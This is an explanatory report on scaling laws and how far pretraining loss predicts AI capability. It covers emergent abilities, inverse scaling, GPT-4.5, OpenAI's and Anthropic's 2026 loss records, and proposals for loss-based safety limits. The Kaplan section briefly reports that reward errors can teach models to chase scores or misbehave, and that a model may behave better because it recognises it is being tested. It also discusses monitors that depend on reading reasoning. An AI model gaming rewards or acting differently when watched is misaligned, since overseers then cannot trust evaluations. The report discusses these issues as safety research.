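OpenAI could have lowered GPT-3's loss by about 0.016 nats with a better split of the same compute. Whether customers would have noticed depends on the third premise of the investment argument, that a lower loss brings useful ability. OpenAI produced the best early evidence for this premise with its next large model, GPT-4, by forecasting the model's results on a coding test as well as its loss.

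### GPT-4's two forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how researchers forecast the final loss from smaller models, which they trained by the same methods with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. If the final run cost $100 million, the largest of these trials would cost $10,000. The researchers fitted a power law with a floor,

L(C) = a × C^b + c

where c is the irreducible loss and b is negative. They measured the loss on code from OpenAI's internal codebase, which they had kept out of the training data. They made the forecast shortly after the main run began and used none of its partial results. GPT-4's final loss came very close to the curve, although the extrapolation covered about fifty times the range that DeepMind's had when it went from its largest trial to Chinchilla.

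To forecast ability, the researchers used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A program checks each answer by running it, and the pass rate for a problem is the share of the model's attempts that work. From models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, they fitted

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = α × C^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants. Suppose the left side is 2.0 for the largest trial and falls by 30% with each tenfold increase in compute. After three such increases it is 0.69, so the typical pass rate (the geometric mean over the problems) rises from 14% to 50%. These numbers are invented, but the steps are the ones OpenAI followed.

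OpenAI dropped the 15 hardest problems from this forecast and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published a chart for only one group, the third easiest, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. OpenAI also could use only problems that every trial model had solved at least once in many attempts, because it could not estimate the logarithm of a pass rate near zero. The method therefore gave no forecast for problems that small models never solve, and those matter most to someone paying for a much larger model.

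Outsiders could not repeat either forecast because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data and compute, and its charts give compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. The formula for the pass rate uses compute rather than loss. Loss and pass rate both improved smoothly with compute while OpenAI kept its methods the same. That fits the third premise, but it doesn't test whether two models that reach the same loss by different methods are equally capable.

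### Abilities that appear abruptly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Besides sudden gains like GPT-3's on addition problems, the paper also cites Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on it at any size, but Google's much larger PaLM did clearly better.

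If abilities really appear this way, a developer can know the next model's loss exactly and still not know what it is buying. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if all ten are right. If the model's average loss on those tokens is l, its probability of producing the whole answer is e^(−10l). In this invented example, ten times the compute halves l:

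| Compute, relative to the start | Loss per answer token | Probability of one right token | Probability of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

The loss falls by the same factor at every step, but the score stays below 2% through the first hundredfold increase in compute, then rises to 61% over the next thousandfold increase. On a test of 1,000 questions, the model in the second row would probably get none right, and a researcher might conclude that it lacked the ability altogether.

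Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo checked this on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family. When they gave credit for partly correct digits, accuracy rose smoothly with size. When they used many more questions, even small models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported on the BIG-bench tasks appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They produced apparently sudden abilities in image-recognition networks, too, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

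The two sides disagree less about the measurements than the titles of their papers suggest. Wei and colleagues had already noticed, on six BIG-bench tasks, that small models' loss on the correct answers improved while their scores stayed near chance. They pointed out that this improvement could not be used to predict the size at which scores would start to rise. A customer who needs a sum also gets no benefit from an answer with most of its digits right, so the jump is real for that customer. The reply is useful because it suggests that a developer may be able to forecast the jump from the underlying quantity, which changes smoothly. OpenAI did this with HumanEval by taking logarithms, which turn e^(−10l) back into a multiple of l. But the developer has to know in advance which task to measure.

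The scoring rule also can't be the whole explanation. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 32 billion parameters and tested them throughout training. On several exams and sets of school mathematics problems, the models scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then improved. The threshold remained when the researchers used scores that give partial credit. Models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well, which is some of the strongest evidence for the third premise. However, the researchers trained all of the models on the same kind of text with the same tokenizer, and tested them before any reinforcement learning.

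Wei (2024) describes next-word prediction on a large corpus as "massively multi-task learning" in *Intuitions on language models*, a set of slides from his time at OpenAI. Predicting some tokens requires grammar, some requires facts and a few require arithmetic, and the loss averages over them all. Suppose one token in 10,000 completes a sum, and the loss on those tokens falls from 5 nats to 0.1 as a model learns to add. The average loss then falls by about 0.0005 nats, which is less than the variation Huang and colleagues found between repeated runs of the same small model, so a developer watching only the average could miss that the model had learned to add.

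### Tasks that got worse with size

A lower loss can even come with worse answers. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, which awarded prizes to 11 tasks. One winner, Hindsight Neglect, describes a bet and asks whether the person was right to take it. In the prompt's worked examples, good bets win and bad bets lose, but in the question, a good bet loses or a bad one wins. Larger models were better at picking up the pattern in the examples, so they more often judged the bet by its result and answered wrongly.

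In other prize-winning tasks, a model had to end a famous saying with an unusual word or accept a new definition of a familiar symbol. Larger models had memorized the usual version more thoroughly and were more likely to repeat it. That habit helps a model predict ordinary text, so training can lower its loss while making it worse at doing what the user asked.

Even larger models reversed many of the trends. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM on the same 11 tasks. Performance got steadily worse with size on only four, while on six it recovered in the largest model. The researchers suggested that medium-sized models are able enough to fall for a distraction, and that large ones can ignore it and do the real task. Giving the model a worked example or letting it reason in steps helped further. OpenAI's smaller models had done steadily worse with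 size on Hindsight Neglect, but GPT-4 answered essentially all the questions correctly.

These recoveries weaken inverse scaling as an argument against building larger models, but they don't show that a larger model's performance on a task can be forecast from smaller ones. Someone who extended the early trend on Hindsight Neglect would have predicted that GPT-4 would do very badly. McKenzie and colleagues concluded from tasks whose trends reversed, in either direction, that such trends are a less reliable guide to larger models than researchers had thought.

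In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined other researchers' published results on 46 tasks. Models improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on 18 of them (39%), a poor success rate for a start-up that depends on one particular ability. On the rest, models got worse, improved suddenly, fluctuated or showed no trend. A seemingly harmless change, such as measuring the loss on a different collection of text, could reverse which of two training sets looked better for a task. The models had fewer than 7 billion parameters, so some tasks without a trend may have been too hard for all of them.

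### GPT-4.5

OpenAI tested what a large improvement in loss would bring when it released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. It was the company's largest model at the time, and OpenAI had not trained it to reason at length before answering. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the GPT-4.5 team distrusted public tests because the questions, or close variants of them, often appear in training data. The team relied instead on the model's loss on internal code kept out of that data. It thought that lower loss improved a model broadly, whereas training a model to reason about particular subjects brought narrow gains.

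GPT-4.5 reached a loss of 0.876 nats on the internal code that OpenAI used for its later record, compared with 0.904 for GPT-4o, but its reception was disappointing. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, and many reviewers found the improvement too small to justify the price. Altman had warned that the model would not "crush benchmarks". Within two months of the release, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for developers in favor of the much cheaper GPT-4.1.

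The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single scale, helps to explain the disappointment. Epoch AI gives these scores:

| Model | Released | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (latest version) | November 2024 | 129.4 | 125.0–131.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 141.5 | 138.6–142.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 141.8 | 139.7–143.1 |
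| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 137.5 | 134.7–139.0 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |

GPT-4.5 scored eight points above GPT-4o, so the third premise, that a lower loss comes with more ability, held in its modest form. GPT-4.5 was also the best model that did not reason at length. But buyers could already choose o1, o3-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reason before they answer and scored higher, so the fourth premise, that ability repays its cost, probably failed.

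### OpenAI's record of its losses

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a record of the losses of GPT-4.5 and the company's other models, which allowed people outside OpenAI to compare them for the first time. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most methods in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. He proposes that developers use the loss to compare their models and to set shared safety standards.

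*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, describes how OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5, on one fixed set of text from its own codebase. OpenAI tested the base models, which had been pretrained but not post-trained. It had held the text out of training, so the models could not simply remember it.

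The Chinese report *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) lists the abilities that Pachocki ties to particular losses. GPT-3.5, at a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in written steps, which made the later reasoning models possible. Models below 0.8 had transformative abilities in cybersecurity and higher mathematics. At about 0.76, models solved one long-standing open problem in mathematics after another, and OpenAI's staff saw answers appear in their workplace chat to questions they had thought about for years.

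These are small changes in loss. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^−0.99, or 37%. At 0.76 the probability is 47%. The perplexity of OpenAI's models, the equivalent number of equally likely choices per token, fell from 2.7 to 2.1. The second model could do original mathematics and the first could not, which few people would guess from the losses alone.

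The relative size of the drop in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 depends on the code's irreducible loss, or entropy, which nobody knows. The drop would remove 16% of the reducible loss if this floor were zero, but 48% if it were 0.60. According to 杨, Pachocki acknowledges that the entropy is unknown and that tiny reductions near the floor may bring very large gains in intelligence. He expects models with losses of 0.68 to 0.70 to show abilities that nobody has yet seen and for which no tests exist.

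Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, replied that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on the scale (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). If he meant every ability, this is slightly overstated, because OpenAI had forecast part of GPT-4's coding score before training ended. But that forecast was for short problems that much smaller models could sometimes solve. Pachocki added the labels for mathematics and cybersecurity after the models had shown what they could do, and he forecast a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 without predicting any ability at that level. A developer could therefore have promised investors a model with a loss of 0.76, but could not have told them that it would solve open problems.

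Mowshowitz also reports doubts about the measurements. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. If the newer tokens were 5% longer on this code, an equally skilled model would have a 5% higher loss per token. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then correspond to 0.86 on GPT-4's scale, and the apparent lack of improvement between the two models would be an artifact. OpenAI also admits that the held-out text set is small. Toby Ord, who had objected to the economics of scaling, suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, partly because newer models train on more code. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

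### Equal losses and unequal scores

The tokenizer matters less for comparing OpenAI's later models with one another. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives their losses together with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Loss (nats per token) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
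| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal OpenAI model, November 2026 | 0.732 | not known |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, yet o3 scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. The three models rank in the same order on Epoch AI's own scores, and its intervals for GPT-4.5 and o3 do not overlap, so Anthropic's choice of tests did not create this pattern.

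*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI had trained o3 to work through a problem at length before answering, and it measured the model's loss before that training began. According to *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply what it knows. The loss measures only the knowledge. Even so, Raschka finds it fascinating how closely the loss has tracked the performance that people perceive.

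The Chinese company DeepSeek built its open reasoning model R1 on the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, so the two have the same pretraining loss and make an even cleaner comparison. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 and R1, released less than a month later, at 139.7. The difference comes from post-training and the longer answers R1 writes as a result.

The gap becomes much larger over several years. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period, the score on Epoch AI's capability scale rose from 126.2 to 153.3. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also had similar losses, but GPT-5.5 scored 21 points higher. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, although OpenAI's loss was hardly moving at the time. Since early 2026, OpenAI's loss has fallen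 several times faster than before, but according to 机器之心, METR found no comparable acceleration in the capability scores.

Loss is still informative about capability. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested how much loss adds to a prediction of capability when the model's release date is also known. He took 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the loss of each one's base model in a way that does not depend on the tokenizer. He then fitted a linear formula to predict the capability score from the loss and the release date. Together, they accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores.

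At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of that gain came without a fall in the loss. Ivanov got much the same result whether he measured the loss on code, web pages or other text, which weakens the objection about code. He could not test OpenAI's models. His formula also doesn't establish causes. The release date stands in for everything that improved over those 18 months, including reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software around the models.

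These results limit how useful a loss forecast is to an investor. If closed models behave like Ivanov's, an investor who knew the next model's loss in advance could account for roughly half of a typical year's improvement. The rest would depend on post-training, which has no scaling law as well tested as the one for pretraining.

### Kaplan on loss as a limit

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December 2026 using the losses of his own company's models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. 机器之心 reports that he also considers loss a much better guide to ability than total training compute, because better methods now get much more out of the same compute.

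Anthropic's losses began at 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and reached 0.295 with Claude 3 Opus a year later. They can't be compared with OpenAI's because the companies used different text. These are the later models for which 机器之心 gives both figures:

| Model | Date | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
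| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

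The three Sonnet models gained more than ten points without any change in loss. Among the seven models of 2026, scores follow loss much more closely. A straight line fitted to those seven accounts for about 90% of the variation in score, with a gain of 5.6 points for each 0.01 drop in loss. At that rate, the fall in loss from 0.279 to 0.250 between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5 would add 16 points, but the score rose by 29. Even this slope probably overstates the effect of loss, because the newer models also had newer post-training. The scores are also imperfect, because Anthropic tests its models in their best internal configuration. It gives Fable 5 a score of 169.9, while Epoch AI gives it 162.5.

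Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go below certain losses until they can understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan has three reservations about basing limits on loss, the most basic being that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Ivanov estimates from his open models that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

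Kaplan also worries that developers would distort the measurement once a limit depended on it, even without meaning to cheat. They could change how the learning rate shrinks at the end of training, add other objectives to next-token prediction, or let the format of their data drift from that of the test text. Any of these could raise the measured loss without making the finished product worse. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so letting it rise would do a developer almost no harm. Making a model look weak on tests of ability is harder, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie to its auditors.

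Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could be brilliant at everything else. A much milder quirk would also matter. If a model gave one correct token in every thousand a probability of one in a trillion, those tokens alone would add 0.028 nats to its loss, which is the whole difference in loss between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

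Kaplan's remaining reservation is that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in one environment's rewards can teach a model to chase scores or behave badly. He offers some early evidence that better base models are easier to align. In an automated audit of four models given the same post-training, the score for misaligned behavior fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan concedes that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may account for part of its good behavior.

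Kaplan's evidence doesn't refute every argument for Pachocki's limit. OpenAI found that, as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which monitors often depend on reading. Kaplan accepts this finding but expects the monitoring models to improve too. He would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores taken after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

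## Whether forecasts or ideas set the pace

About half of the yearly improvement in the open models that Ivanov studied came without any fall in loss, so larger pretraining runs, whose losses were forecast well, can't explain all of it. Some people argue that forecasts set the pace of AI progress because the scaling laws made returns look predictable, which attracted money for the compute that made models better. Others argue that ideas set the pace by changing how much a given amount of compute improves a model. Progress may also depend on both, if good ideas achieve little without a large budget and more spending soon stops improving models unless new ideas arrive.

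### Who holds each view

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument for scale in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first tried building human knowledge of the subject into their systems. General methods that could use more computation later outperformed those systems. Sutton attributed this to computation continually getting cheaper, which would happen even if nobody could forecast a model's loss.

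Dario Amodei holds a similar view, which he calls the "big blob of compute" hypothesis and dates to 2017. He thinks progress depends mostly on the amount of compute, the amount and quality of data, and a training objective that keeps working at larger scale, and much less on clever techniques. The 2020 scaling law, which he helped develop, added the forecast that turned this view into a case for spending.

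Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who used to lead the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that ideas set the pace. She notes that small models keep overtaking much larger ones from a year or two earlier, which size can't explain, and that scaling laws predict loss much better than performance on tasks. Sutskever's remark that there are now more companies than ideas supports the same view.

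Amodei and Hooker have also given reasons to think that scale and ideas depend on each other. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei guessed that better methods were cutting the compute needed for a given ability about fourfold a year. He added that companies spend the saving on a more capable model. Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea often succeeds because it suits the chips of its day, so the available hardware affects which ideas look good.

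### The 2022 revision in months

The 2022 revision is a useful test because it was almost purely an idea. It needed no new chips and no new architecture, only a different division of the same compute. Its value can be converted into the time that growing budgets would have taken to make up for the mistake:

months = 12 × ln(compute multiplier) / ln(yearly growth in compute)

The result depends on how fast compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Sevilla and Roldán that the training compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year, or doubles every 5.9 months. By New York Times estimates, OpenAI's training compute grew fifty-million-fold in the eight years from GPT-1 to GPT-6 Astra, which implies a doubling every 3.8 months.

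A recent disclosure suggests slower growth in training compute. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. That is at most 317 times the compute used for GPT-3 six years earlier. If this is typical of frontier models, training compute has grown at most 2.6-fold a year, doubling every 8.7 months at the fastest.

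| Compute multiplier | Doubling every 3.8 months | Every 5.9 months | Every 8.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (GPT-3) | 2.5 months | 4.0 months | 5.9 months |
| 2.0 (Gopher) | 3.8 months | 5.9 months | 8.7 months |
| 2.9 (Megatron-Turing NLG) | 5.8 months | 9.1 months | 13.4 months |

At the often-quoted rate of one doubling every five months, the range is about three and a half to eight months. By most of these estimates, the mistake set developers back less than a year.

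The mistaken 2020 split of compute between model size and training data went uncorrected for 26 months, from January 2020 to March 2022. At 4.1-fold a year, compute grows about 21-fold in that time. Correcting the split would have added a further factor of 1.6 to 2.9. Larger compute budgets therefore contributed much more than the correction could have over the same period, which counts in favor of scale.

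But the conversion treats the error as a one-time loss, when the loss would have grown with larger training runs. With the corrected constants, a developer who followed the 2020 rule exactly at 10²⁵ FLOPs would need 17 times the compute of the best split, which is two years of growth at 4.1-fold a year. The idea was worth a few months to OpenAI in 2020, but much more to a company planning a run thirty times larger. The conversion also leaves out the cost of serving oversized models.

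### Compute or attention

DeepMind directly compared the two recommendations with two runs of 10²¹ FLOPs each. Together they took about 0.35% of the compute of Gopher, whose size the results put in doubt. The larger experiment behind the IsoFLOP curves took about 5.5 × 10²² FLOPs, or a tenth of Gopher's compute, assuming that its nine budgets rose by a constant factor from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs and that each covered ten model sizes. About half of Gopher's compute was excess, so running the experiment first would have saved DeepMind more compute than it used.

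The same experiment would have taken about 17% of GPT-3's compute, less than GPT-3's excess of 39%, so it would also have saved OpenAI compute overall, although by a smaller margin.

The later corrections cost even less. Even if all of the roughly 900 runs by Porian and colleagues had been as large as the largest, they would have used 7% of GPT-3's compute and cost about $44,000 at the rental price used above. Companies that could train a 175-billion-parameter model therefore had enough compute to check its ratio of parameters to training data.

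Developers missed the error in the 2020 rule more for lack of attention than for lack of compute. Few people had a reason to check the rule, because the fitted line was almost perfectly straight, GPT-3's loss had landed near it, and each new model was better than the last. University researchers might have checked it out of curiosity, but they worked with budgets of around 10¹⁹ FLOPs, where the 2020 and 2022 rules give nearly the same answer. Porian and colleagues could find the causes of the error with little compute in 2024 partly because DeepMind had already reported that the rule was wrong.

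Large budgets also made the question worth asking. A developer planning another Gopher has reason to train 400 models to find out why half of a run is wasted, but that would not be worthwhile for a $100 run. In this case, spending on scale drew attention to the idea, though two years late.

### Dividing past progress between scale and ideas

A fair test of whether ideas set the pace has to count all of them, and the 2022 revision is only one. The most cited attempt is by Ho and colleagues in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They used the results of hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one. According to Gundlach and colleagues, they found that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 22,000 over the whole period, while the compute used for training rose by a factor of about 10 million.

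A 22,000-fold gain in about a decade means that efficiency doubled every eight or nine months. Because the gains from compute and methods multiply, their shares depend on their logarithms. Compute contributed 7 factors of ten and better methods 4.3, so scale accounts for 62% of the combined gain and ideas for 38%.

Both figures describe the past, and the one for ideas may be too high. Newer models tend to be both larger and better designed, so it is easy to misattribute the effect of one improvement to the other in a statistical fit. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this could lower the estimated gain by about a factor of ten. The share of ideas would then be 32%.

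In "On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI", Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They replaced components of a small modern Transformer with older versions, one at a time, including the activation function, position encoding, normalization, learning-rate schedule and optimizer. They measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and common learning-rate schedules hardly differed.

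The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, gives a 21.7-fold gain, but the researchers found only a 7.9-fold gain when they compared a modern Transformer directly with an LSTM. Even with generous estimates from other studies for everything they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, far short of 22,000-fold.

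Most of the missing gain appeared when they varied the compute. They trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million and compared how fast the losses fell. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target loss and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to 2017 compute budgets gives a factor of 77, not far from the 60 that Ho and colleagues had attributed to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

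A Transformer with all the later components removed improved with compute at almost the same rate as a modern one. Those components therefore save about the same proportion of compute at any budget, while the Transformer itself saves a larger proportion as budgets grow.

At 2023 budgets, the changes that Gundlach and colleagues could account for produced a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM. Moving from the LSTM to a Transformer trained by the 2020 rule contributed a factor of 352, and the 2022 revision contributed a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two ideas account for 72% and 16% of the measured progress, or 88% together. About half a dozen smaller ideas account for the rest.

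These numbers come from a very long extrapolation. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest Transformer in the study would take about 10¹⁷ FLOPs to train, and Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²², which is 130,000 times larger. The 2020 law went wrong because it relied on slopes measured on small models, and the 352 figure depends on the same kind of slope. The 3.7 figure also rests on the assumption that developers followed the 2020 rule exactly, which they didn't. The finding that the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows is much safer, because it already appears within the range of the experiments.

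Gundlach and colleagues cast doubt on the view that new ideas produce a steady rate of progress. Efficiency seems to improve every year, but training budgets also grow every year. Much of the yearly gain may come from one idea, the 2017 transformer, which improves efficiency more as models get larger.

### Why the shares depend on the reference point

Suppose an old design and a new one have the same loss at a small budget, defined as 1. Above that budget, the new design's loss falls faster, so with a budget of C it matches the loss the old design reaches with a budget of C^1.2.

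| Budget of the new design | Budget the old design needs for the same loss | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 4.0 |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 |

If budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, the new design's advantage over the old one grows by about a third each year, even without any further ideas. A researcher would therefore be right to report rapid algorithmic progress when comparing each year's model with the old design, and also right to report none when comparing it with the new design.

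The order of events also changes the shares. Suppose a company moves from the old design at a budget of 10 to the new design at 100,000. Its models improve as much as if it had kept the old design and raised its budget 100,000-fold, whichever change it makes first. If it changes the design first, while budgets are small, that change is equivalent to a 1.6-fold budget increase. Measured in logarithms, the idea's share of the improvement is then 4%, and scale accounts for the rest. If the company raises the budget first, the design change is equivalent to a 10-fold increase, and the idea's share is 20%.

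In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, uses an invented example to show what this means for a company's own estimates. The company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOPs in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOPs to match the 2026 model, so the company reports a roughly 3.3-fold efficiency gain. But if it had tried the 2026 methods at the 2025 budget, the old methods would have needed only 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain.

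Davidson thinks the difference is small, because companies probably compare models only months apart. That is reasonable for a single year, but over ten years a yearly gain that is too high by a third compounds to an overestimate of about 18-fold. The choice of reference therefore matters a great deal for historical studies such as the one by Ho and colleagues.

### Better data against better models

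Neither Ho and colleagues nor Gundlach and colleagues could say much about data. Gundlach and colleagues found estimates of up to a threefold gain from better selection of training text, but judged them too uncertain to include. Loss is also a poor measure of such gains, because a model trained on text similar to the test text will have a lower loss on it without necessarily being more capable.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared models by their scores on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They then trained models on combinations of recipes and text from different years, with compute budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from 2025. The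 text ranges from about 9 billion tokens of web pages recommended by Reddit users to far larger web scrapes, which researchers had filtered with models trained to recognize useful text.

At the largest budget, six years of better data improved results as much as a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and six years of better recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two thirds of the progress. Adding the two effects explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the benefit of a new recipe depended little on which collection of text was used.

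The study's training runs are far smaller than those at the frontier. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOPs costs about $19 at the price that puts GPT-3's computation at $600,000. Small models have little capacity, so they gain a lot when researchers remove poor text. Large models can absorb more poor text, and a developer who filters too strictly has to repeat the remaining text many times. Patel and Han acknowledge this and expect data quality to matter less for larger models.

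They also think their result understates the value of work on models. As developers use more parameters, longer passages and more chips, training becomes unstable or runs out of memory. Many improvements to architecture and software exist mainly to prevent this. Experiments on a small model show almost no benefit from these improvements, because the small model would have trained well without them.

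Patel and Han's finding that most progress came from data doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues' finding that most came from architecture. Patel and Han start with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their comparison can't include the gain from adopting the Transformer, the largest in the other study. They also stop at a compute budget where the 2020 and 2022 rules agree, so their comparison could hardly have shown an effect from the 2022 revision.

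The result is hard to credit to scale or ideas alone. A better collection of text takes ideas about what to keep, but also money to gather the text and compute to train the filters. Patel and Han don't measure how much each contributed.

### OpenAI's loss since early 2026

Historical studies end before the period that matters most to today's investors, but OpenAI's record of its own losses, which Pachocki published in November, covers it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models, leaving out the newest internal one. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 until the trend changed in February 2026. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 nats a year, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio ranges from four to ten depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet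 och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

If compute grows by the same factor every year, standard scaling laws predict that the reducible loss will fall by the same fraction every year. Since less is left each time, the yearly fall should slowly shrink in absolute terms.

Compute alone would have had to grow many times over to produce the new rate. Lowering a loss of 0.90, roughly that of OpenAI's models in late 2025, by 0.156 would take about 45 times the compute with the 2020 law's exponent of 0.05 and no floor. It would take about 60 times with a floor of 0.60 and the exponent from DeepMind's corrected formula. Both calculations use exponents fitted to other text, but both results are far larger than an ordinary year's growth in compute.

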